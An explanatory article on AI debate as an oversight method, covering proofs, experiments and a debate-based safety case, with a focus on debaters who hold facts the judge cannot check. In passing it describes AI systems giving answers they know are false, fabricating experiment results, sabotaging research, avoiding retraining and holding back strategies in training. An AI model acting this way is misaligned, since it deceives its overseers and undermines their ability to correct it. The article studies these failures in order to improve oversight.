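# AI debate when the debaters know facts the judge cannot check

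## What AI debate is and what it means to know something the judge cannot check

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily assess. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks a winner. Developers can then train the debaters on the verdicts, which makes the behavior that wins debates more common. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

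Debate addresses a weakness in training from human feedback, which depends on a person being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes how a system may give confident answers that withstand human scrutiny even though the system knows they are false. In a debate, a second system of equal ability has a reason to expose the falsehood. Whether it can depends on what it knows and what it can show the judge.

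### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to choose the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every consideration for and against every destination. Similarly,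 a novice can judge a game of Go between masters by counting the score at the end.

The proposal rests on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and not in others. Eight years later, in 2026, Irving was still cautious about the whole family of methods in which AI systems help supervise AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, that none of those now in use "definitely work at scale".

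In the original game, both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters usually assign the sides and make one debater argue for a false answer. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained for long enough should learn to be honest.

### A picture that only the debaters can see

The debaters in the first AI debate experiment had information that was hidden from the judge. In 2018, AI systems could not sustain an argument in ordinary language, and most were weaker than people at the tasks of interest. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters an advantage in information rather than reasoning, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

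The hidden source was a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, both players saw the whole picture. Each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and they took turns uncovering one bright pixel at a time. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted the uncovered pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though a picture counted as a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. A search program chose the moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge, so the results are close to those of ideal play.

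Much of the honest player's success depended on the liar having to commit to a digit. When the liar did not have to commit and could win on any wrong guess, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the lies that succeeded under commitment were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because players could uncover only bright pixels. The best disproof of an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would be bright, and the honest player knew of such spots but could not show them to the judge.

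OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page that accompanied the paper, describes a version for human players that adds speech. The players can say anything, true or false, about a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each can uncover one pixel, which is always genuine. Alice, who is honest, points to a cat's green eye. Bob has to describe the same spot differently, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle she has drawn, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice uncovers. One pixel is enough because Bob could use his own to expose Alice if she misstated a colour, and if he doesn't use it, he concedes the point. OpenAI staff played the game informally and found that the honest player tended to win, which is encouraging but not a formal measurement.

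The threat works because Bob has also seen the photograph and no player can fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues recognized that debate can fail without the second condition, since two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Who has the information, and can the judge test it?

Private information is anything relevant to the state (the fact the question is about) that at least one debater knows and the judge does not. It is *shared* when both debaters have it, *one-sided* when only one does, and *split* when each has a different part. Who has it matters because a debater must know that a claim is a lie to refute it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is about whether an AI system can prove a claim to its overseer without revealing the secret behind the proof. It gives two formal definitions of privacy in debate, which differ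 in which debaters receive the secret.

The debater must also get the judge to see the lie, which depends on what the judge can check, meaning what the judge can learn about the state without taking a debater's word for it. *Hard evidence* is a document, quotation or record that a debater can show or withhold but cannot forge. For example, a debater can produce a signed receipt only if somebody signed one. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) uses the economists' term "partial verification" for the general case, in which the true state of the world restricts what an agent can do. A *limited check* lets the judge test some of what the debaters know, such as one item out of many. An *uncheckable claim* is one that a debater could make equally well whether it is true or false, and that no check can test.

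Every combination turns up in ordinary disputes that a third person has to settle:

| | Hard evidence | A limited check | Nothing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Two flatmates dispute who paid the rent, and both have the bank statement. | Two brothers know what is in twenty sealed boxes, and the buyer may open one. | Two friends saw how a coin landed before it rolled down a drain. |
| **One-sided** | An employee has a signed letter promising a bonus, which the new manager has never seen. | A seller knows a car's faults, a rival dealer does not, and the buyer has time for one short drive. | A claimant knows how much her back hurts, the insurer does not, and no scan can show it. |
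| **Split** | Two sisters each hold some of their late father's loan papers, and the executor needs them all. | Two cooks each made half of a buffet, and a guest with an allergy can inspect the packaging for one dish. | Two former partners each know what they privately meant by a spoken agreement. |

The digit game belongs in the top left cell, with a limit on how much evidence the players may show. The boundaries between cells are less firm than a table makes them look. A signed letter is hard evidence only as long as the players can't forge the signature. If they can, and the judge can't recognise a forgery, the letter is a claim the judge can't check.

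### A missing fact and a missing calculation

A judge who has every relevant fact may also be unable to work out the answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some very large number. The judge knows the number and what a prime is, and the answer follows from those facts, but counting would take far too long. Debate can help. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The paper's best-known theorem concerns this kind of difficulty. It is about how hard a question a judge with modest computing power can settle through debate.

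Repeated halving cannot reveal how a hidden coin landed, because that fact does not follow from anything the judge has. The judge must either get something they can check or take a debater's word for it. Replacing a debater who thinks better than the judge with one who knows more is therefore a bigger change than it looks. A game with a hidden picture can show that debate draws out hidden facts when players can uncover pieces of them, but it is only indirect evidence about judges who have all the facts and cannot follow their consequences.

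*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) contrasts studies in which the judge lacks decisive evidence, often because experimenters hide a text from the judge, with its own tests in domains where answers can be verified. How much debate helps seems to depend heavily on the gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) surveys earlier studies and reports that debate helped when the debaters knew more than the judge, but gave the judge little benefit once experimenters removed that advantage.

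In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their debaters no hidden text. They relied instead on a gap in ability, with a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, arguing before lay people and weaker models. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it, brought no gain, and the results for the weaker models were mixed. However, the topics were scientific and technical developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). Someone who has never heard of mirror life lacks facts as well as skill, and outside pure mathematics the two gaps usually occur together.

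### The pump seal

Suppose a judge must decide whether the seal on a pump is sound. Debater A argues that it is, and debater B argues that it is not. The judge's *prior*, the probability the judge gives to an answer before the debate, is 0.7 for "sound". Technicians write a maintenance log only when they find a leak, and they have written one for 60% of unsound seals and for no sound ones. If there is a log for this seal, B has it and can either show it or withhold it. Nobody can forge a log.

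The *posterior* is the judge's probability after the debate. If B shows a log, the posterior for "sound" is 0. If B shows nothing, and the judge expects B to show any log it has, the silence counts slightly in A's favour. Sound seals make up 0.7 of all cases, and unsound seals without a log make up 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the posterior for "sound" is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.12), or about 0.85. The judge therefore answers "not sound" on seeing a log and "sound" otherwise.

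The winner scores 1 and the loser −1, so the debate is a *zero-sum game*, in which one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. If B shows every log it has, B wins in 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of cases and A wins in the other 0.82, which gives A an average score of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If B hides its logs, A always wins and scores 1, so B does better by showing them. Nothing A says can change the verdict, because the judge relies only on the log. The two debaters are therefore in *equilibrium*, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The *value of the game* is 0.64 for A and −0.64 for B, the average score that each can guarantee whatever the other does.

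The value measures how well the debaters do, but the judge cares about reaching the right answer. If B can show the log whenever one exists, the judge is right in 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88 of cases, against 0.7 on the prior alone. The remaining 0.12 are unsound seals without a log. B may know that such a seal leaks, but B would say that whether or not it was true, so the judge learns nothing from the claim. The judge gets these cases wrong even when both debaters play as well as they can. If only A has the log, A withholds it, B has nothing to show, and the judge is right in only 0.7 of cases.

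A *guarantee* for debate is a proof that, under stated assumptions, debaters who play well lead the judge to the right answer. In the pump example, any such proof would need assumptions about who has the log and what the judge can check.

### An open question for economists

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists problems on which it wants to fund research in *Our priority research areas*. The section for economists, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, points to several bodies of theory about informed parties who choose what to reveal. They include cheap talk, where a party can make any claim without penalty or proof; the disclosure of verifiable information, where a party may withhold information but cannot falsify it; and persuasion, where a party shapes what the other side will learn. For further reading, AISI recommends the discussion of information asymmetries in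 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that lists deception among the problems private information can lead to when AI systems interact.

AISI also notes that developers can change an AI system's aims by training it on its past behaviour, whereas most of the economics takes a seller's interests as given. A system that is aware of this may try to avoid the change. The first problem on AISI's list is how debate protocols are affected when AI systems with their own aims disclose only what suits them, and under what assumptions the protocols fail.

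## What the proofs about debate assume each party knows

The best-known guarantee for debate comes from *AI safety via debate*. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and proved that, with two perfect debaters, the program could settle much harder questions than it seems able to answer alone. Their proof assumes that the judge and both debaters have the same facts, because all of them can read the whole question, and that they differ only in how much they can compute. Later proofs relax some of the original conditions but keep a version of this assumption.

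### The PSPACE theorem

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can reuse memory, so PSPACE includes problems whose obvious solutions take exponentially many steps. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules limit the number of turns.

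The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length. Alone, such a judge can solve only problems that take polynomial time. If one debater can offer a supporting argument, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Further replies let the judge settle harder problems, up to all of PSPACE when the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question.

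The proof uses a standard result: it is possible to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a formula in which "there is" alternates with "for every". Here is a small formula of this kind, in which each letter is either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

*There is an a such that for every b there is a c for which (a or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c).*

Alice claims the formula is true and chooses the letters that follow "there is". Bob claims it is false and chooses the letter that follows "for every".

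1. Alice sets a = 1. If she chose 0, Bob could answer b = 0 and make (a or b) false.
2. Bob sets b = 0.
3. Alice sets c = 1, the opposite of Bob's choice.
4. The judge puts the three values into the formula and gets (1 or 0), (0 or 1) and (1 or 0). All three are true, so Alice wins.

If Bob had chosen b = 1, Alice would have answered c = 0 and still won. She can always win because the formula is true. If Alice instead had to choose both a and c before Bob chose b, the new formula would be false, and Bob could always win by copying c. If b and c are both 1, (not b or not c) fails, and if they are both 0, (b or c) fails.

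A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, and the judge checks only the one the debaters choose. The judge has the whole formula and can evaluate it on those values without help. It never has to believe a debater, because "a = 1" is a move in a game, like placing a stone in Go, and cannot be a lie.

### Four premises and what private information does to them

The theorem assumes that the judge has the full input, that the final check is reliable, that both debaters see every move, and that both can compute optimal play.

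The damage is easiest to see when the judge's copy of the input is incomplete. Let s be 1 if the pump seal from the earlier example is sound and 0 if it is not, and replace a with s. The formula becomes "for every b there is a c for which (s or b) and (b or c) and (not b or not c)", which is true exactly when the seal is sound. With perfect play, Bob sets b = 0 and Alice sets c = 1, so the verdict depends on (s or 0), which equals s. If the judge can inspect the seal, that settles the dispute. If only the debaters can inspect it, Alice says that s is 1, Bob says that it is 0, and the judge still has only the prior of 0.7.

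The judge can start without the entire input, because the debaters can reveal genuine pieces of it, as in the pixel games. But the judge still needs a true copy of whichever piece the dispute ends up depending on.

The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. People do make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. AI judges are not a safe substitute for people. When Carro and colleagues tested models without first giving them a belief about the topic, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, though that drop could be chance. Private information causes a different kind of error, because even a judge who reasons flawlessly has to guess if the last step depends on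 a fact that only the debaters know.

Human error still matters when the work is split into small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who tests an AI system's claim one detail at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the person performs each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of surviving 20 checks, even if the system answers every question well.

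Wrong verdicts can do disproportionate harm in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must work out the judge's rule from the verdicts. The earlier proofs assume that the debaters already know the rule. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes only d mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k corrupted ones, the number of mistakes need not be much more than k.

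Debaters need to see every earlier move because the order of "there is" and "for every" in a formula determines what each debater knows when choosing a value. If Alice must choose c in the original formula without seeing Bob's b, she can no longer be sure of picking the opposite of b. She wins only half the time if Bob chooses at random, even though the formula is still true. But hiding messages can also help the judge. In cross-examination, separate copies of a debater answer without hearing one another, which extends debate to a larger class of problems called NEXP.

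Debaters can also hide their reasoning from each other. Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". This could let one debater learn what the other privately knows, but the judge still could not see the seal.

The last premise, that both debaters can compute optimal play, is about ability. Extra computing power in one debater does no harm as long as the honest debater can find its own winning moves. Even if Bob is a billion times faster than Alice, he can only choose b = 0 or b = 1, and Alice has a winning answer to each.

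One debater may know a fact about the input that the other does not. Suppose that only Alice knows s, and she claims that the seal is sound. Bob, who argues against her, cannot tell which of them is right, and more computing will not help him, because both values of s fit everything he knows. If the input is long and the judge can look up one item in it, Bob does not know which item to point to. Irving and colleagues propose using the same network for both debaters. This gives them equal skill, but not equal knowledge if one copy has read a file that the other has not.

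How much this matters depends on where AI systems' advantage over people comes from. Lechner and colleagues argue that it probably comes less from computation than from learned facts about the world. A widely held thesis in computer science is that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. From this they infer that even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems debate theory covers. When a system appears to do so, as AlphaFold does with protein structures, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. The gap in computation still matters, because a polynomial-time task can take a person a century. But if Lechner and colleagues are right, a theorem that assumes all parties know the same facts leaves out much of what makes such systems hard to supervise.

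### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem assumes the honest debater can compute for as long as it needs, which may mean exponentially many steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove this assumption. They consider tasks that a person could check in full but only with great effort, such as a long legal contract in which every clause must be right. They model the task as a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgment. They represent that judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query in one step. The oracle can also stand for search results or readings from a camera or sensor.

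In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, little more than doing the task once, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes a constant number of queries to the oracle, however long the task is.

Suppose Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and Bob disagrees. They find the disputed step by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example, except that Alice now states what the computation looks like at each midpoint. About 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one. The judge carries out that step, and consults a person if the step requires human judgment. In a version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step at once and Bob points to the one he thinks is wrong.

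People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem for an oracle whose answers vary. In their example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob challenges this estimate, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the fraction who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

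The number of queries grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. If K does not depend on T, the number of queries doesn't either. It can still be large, since with K = 1 the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates raises this probability. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows, but anyone who wanted to run the protocol would need much smaller constants.

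Both theorems require that the judge can query the same oracle as the debaters. The debaters query it by predicting what people would say, and the judge by asking people. Suppose both debaters have seen the raw data of a caffeine study and know that the researchers mixed up the caffeine and placebo groups. The published text gives no hint of this, and only 10% of raters who read it would call the study flawed. If Alice reports what she knows and says 0.95, Bob can challenge her, about 10% of the raters will call the study flawed, and Alice will lose, so to win she should say 0.10 instead.

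Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the raters lack a fact, debate that works as its designers intended is guaranteed to reproduce, with little human effort, what people without that fact would conclude. If the oracle that defines correctness is instead something like a sensor that only the debaters can read, the judge cannot make the final query and the theorem does not apply.

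Using only one debater does not solve this problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and they look for proofs that need only one debater. A single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but the classical method needs an exact mathematical description of the whole computation and fails when a step consults a black-box oracle. Chen and colleagues overcome this limitation when a small fraction of wrong oracle answers cannot change the result, and when the oracle has a simple algebraic form. In both cases the judge still spot-checks the system's answers against the oracle.

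The same limit applies to the newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of the papers. If Bob randomly picks one of the papers she counted as support, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If Alice claims that only 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob can object that a single error would overturn her conclusion, and she loses. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But the debate still ends with a human judgment on one small claim, and Bob gains nothing from finding a misreported paper if the judge cannot read it.

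Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theory of debate also models human judgment as a black box. They prove that, for the problems they study, no protocol that uses human judgment only as a black box needs substantially fewer queries than theirs.

### How much the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the question or the debate record, to decide the debate. For every problem in PSPACE with an n-bit input, inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n is enough. For an input of a million bits, that is around 20 bits.

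Again, one debater does the whole computation and the other points to a mistake. If a circuit (a network of simple logical operations) can solve the problem, Alice writes down the output of every operation. Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the name, then Alice's values for that operation and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits for the name and 3 for the values. One line of the paper describes the circuit's input as unknown to the debaters, but the proofs work only if both can see it.

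The judge reads very little of the input but may need to read any bit that can affect the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show why in a proof that a judge needs at least roughly log n queries, even if the judge chooses them at random and may be wrong a third of the time. They take two inputs that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. Alice plays as she honestly would on the input where she is right, and Bob does the same on the input where he is right. The resulting debate could have happened on either input, with one honest debater each time. A judge who does not read the differing bit must treat both inputs alike and will be wrong on one of them.

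In the pump seal formula, for example, Bob plays b = 0 and Alice plays c = 1 whether or not the seal is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the argument for a judge who could have read the bit but did not. It applies equally to a judge who cannot read the bit, even though both debaters know it. The low number of queries saves the judge time only when the judge has access to the input.

### The 2025 safety case sketch

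A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to answer honestly. The developer would have to defend four claims:

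1. Training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, so that it plays the game well.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during use, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The requirement for good human input is part of the claim about wrong answers. Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that expands every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of argument. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the answers are mostly true. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the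 other's subclaims, but the same structure would suit other protocols.

The imaginary process gives true answers only if the judges are not systematically wrong about the world and the simulation is not systematically wrong about the judges. Random errors should cancel out over training, but the errors caused by a missing fact are not random. If the agent reports an experiment it never ran and the judges see only the finished paper, every judge lacks the same fact, and exploring more arguments will not supply it. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline datacentre that developers reset after each run. The debates also cover the agent's individual actions, so a judge could catch the fabrication, but only with a record of those actions that the agent cannot alter.

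The other claims depend indirectly on good human input. Playing the game well helps little if the verdicts reward the wrong answers, and continued training relies on the same verdicts. The argument about harm needs an error rate that the developer can trust. In an online version of the sketch, UK AISI lists good human input among the requirements for debate to reward the right behaviour. The list also includes a way around arguments whose flaws are too hard to find, and evidence that the debaters are not holding back strategies in training.

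Buhl and colleagues expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to get right, and they do not think current techniques support a strong argument overall. They suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. The judge of a mathematical problem usually has all the relevant facts, so accurate verdicts there would be weak evidence that judges can be accurate when the debaters know more than they do.

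*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where the safety case accompanies a system throughout its life. Alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. This timing matters for debate because a judge can consult a log of the agent's experiments only if the developers decided to keep one before the experiments began.

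## Keeping debaters from seeing each other's messages

A designer can create private information by stopping one debater from seeing what another has written. Police do something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms, so that the suspects can't adjust their stories to match as they go. The suspects have to rely on what they agreed beforehand, and any gap in that agreement may show up as a contradiction. Developers can do the same with a single AI system by copying it and keeping the copies from seeing each other's messages.

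### Cross-examination

The idea came out of debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which human debaters argued over short, tricky physics problems. The aim was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by changing what their words meant. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water has to spill. If it means the ice plus the air inside, an increase would make water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported the point being challenged, and an honest opponent limited to 250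 characters had trouble explaining this to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. The debater can ask about anything the opponent has written, and a copy of the opponent saved just after writing that passage answers without knowing how the debate continued. The debater can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who sees nothing else from the questioning. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air is included, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. Barnes and colleagues had the impression from their own trials that the rule helped.

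Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same name for their fully public method, in which one debater points to an error in the other's written-out computation.

### A computation too big to describe

Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps. If she could tell the judge exactly what was in the computer's memory at each midpoint, repeatedly halving the computation would narrow the dispute to one step in only 100 rounds. But if the memory holds more than the judge could read in the whole debate, she can give only a vague description that fits many exact states.

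Bob can handle the first halving because the start and the claimed end are still definite. The midpoint that follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the midpoint that would lead to Alice's answer. Bob asks Alice for that bit and challenges the half that her reply contradicts. After another halving or so, the descriptions of both ends and the middle are vague. Many exact midpoints fit the start and many fit the end, but none fits both, and Bob cannot make Alice commit to one midpoint with a feasible number of questions.

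With cross-examination, Bob can question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate, which do not know which half he has since attacked. Barnes and colleagues work through a case in which Alice has a definite memory state in mind for every step, and her copies report each bit of it correctly more than half the time. Bob knows these states, so at every halving he can pick a half that contains an error. Eventually they disagree about a single step, which has few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice states the bits she originally had in mind, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks the saved copies for it. The chance that ten copies all fail to give the original bit is less than one in a thousand, so he can almost certainly show the judge a contradiction.

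Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination raises the power of debate between perfect players from PSPACE to *NEXP*, or nondeterministic exponential time. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time. It contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger.

A judge can use a proof too long for anyone to read, as a seating plan illustrates. Alice claims she can seat three feuding cousins at two tables with no two together, which is impossible. If she hears which pair Bob is asking about, she can always place those two apart. But if Bob asks separate copies of Alice about one cousin each, the copies have to follow a plan she made beforehand, and every plan puts two cousins at the same table. Bob asks about those two, and the judge sees the clash. The same method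 works for 2¹⁰⁰ guests if the judge has a short rule for which of them are feuding, because the judge needs only two entries from the plan.

### Why the debaters have to be copies

Bob has to know which guests to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because the two debaters are copies of each other and so "know everything the other knows". Bob can then predict what Alice's copies will answer, or how often they will give each answer if their answers vary. The proof depends on this prediction at every halving, since Bob must choose the part that contains the error before anyone has written down the details.

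With three cousins, Bob could guess, and he would name a clashing pair at least a third of the time. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ feuding pairs and Alice's plan seats only one of them together, his guess would almost certainly be wrong. More computing power would not help, because Bob cannot calculate which of many faulty plans Alice chose. If Bob is a different model, he may not think of the same plan. If Alice took her plan from a file that only she has read, even an exact copy of her would know only that the plan must contain a mistake, not where it is.

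Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that a judge who questions two cooperating systems separately can settle every problem in NEXP, without an opponent who can predict the answers. Their method turns the whole problem into algebra so that random spot checks are likely to expose a mistake anywhere. Like the classical method for a single debater, it fails when some steps consist of asking a person for a judgment. Cross-examination avoids the algebra by having Bob look for the mistake, which requires Bob to know where to look.

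A debater may not know what its copy has worked out, even when both have read the same things. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues imagined racing against a copy of himself, each with a different puzzle to solve. He would spend all his time on his own puzzle and learn nothing the copy had worked out about the other puzzle. Another commenter replied that the debaters could share activations as well as weights, for example as two outputs of one network, but called such details uncertain.

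A dishonest Alice wants her copies to agree with one another without Bob predicting what they will say, but Bob is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this problem to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think the game has no equilibrium, so AI systems trained on it might behave erratically.

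Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues devised a substitute for copying. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters return to the point that the question was about, the opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once they get through a debate without going back, each has been able to predict every answer that mattered. The method relies on good faith, since a debater who is about to lose could keep finding reasons to go back.

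### Refereed games

Decades before anyone proposed AI debate, *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) analysed games in which each player can see parts of the position that the other cannot. Hiding parts of the position makes it much harder to work out who will win. For the hardest such games, the time required grows as the exponential of an exponential. If one player cannot change the visible part of the position, so that the other plays blindfold, a program can find the winner with an exponential amount of memory.

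A judge can make use of this difficulty. If a question has the same answer as "who wins this game?", the judge can learn the answer by refereeing the game between two perfect players, without working it out.

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies a game close to debate. Two players with unlimited computing power argue for "yes" and "no" before a polynomial-time judge, and all three can read the whole question. The judge carries the messages and decides how much of each player's conversation to pass on to the other. The players may randomize their moves, which they need to do when they cannot see what they are responding to.

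What such a judge can decide depends on what the players see and remember. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the results:

- If both players see everything, the judge can settle the problems in PSPACE.
- If the judge hides messages but both players remember all they have seen, the judge can settle the problems in EXP, those that a program can solve in exponential time. Feige and Kilian proved that this takes many rounds when the right side has to win by a clear margin. A single round gives only PSPACE.
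- If the player arguing for "yes" also forgets earlier parts of the game, and the opponent does not, the judge can settle the problems in NEXP. If only the player arguing for "no" forgets, the class is coNEXP, in which the "no" answers have the exponentially long proofs.

Making Alice forget her earlier answers has much the same effect as copying her. If she cannot remember what she said about one cousin, she cannot adjust what she says about the next, so she has to follow a plan. Her copies also resemble a team whose members want the same result but cannot communicate. Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, place team games with hidden information in NEXP when the number of moves is bounded. Without a bound, no program can work out the winner in every case.

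Part of the judge's extra power comes from hiding its coin tosses from the debaters. *RG*, a reference entry on refereed games, notes that a judge whose coin tosses are public can decide only the problems in PSPACE.

### Judges with very little memory

*Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) studies a judge who reads the debate without asking questions. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Bob sees everything Alice writes, but he can send some messages privately to the judge. *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2018) compares Alice to a deaf debater who knows only what her opponent chooses to write on a board. The debate has *complete information* if Alice sees all of Bob's messages, *partial information* if he may hide some, and *zero information* if he hides them all.

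The table shows which problems each kind of judge can decide, according to results that Demirci and Say prove or restate. P is the set of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Logarithmic memory can hold a position in the question but not the whole question. Fixed memory stays the same size however long the question is.

| The judge's limits | Complete information | Partial information | Zero information |
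|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time, no coin tosses | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic memory, no time limit, no coin tosses | P | EXP | PSPACE |
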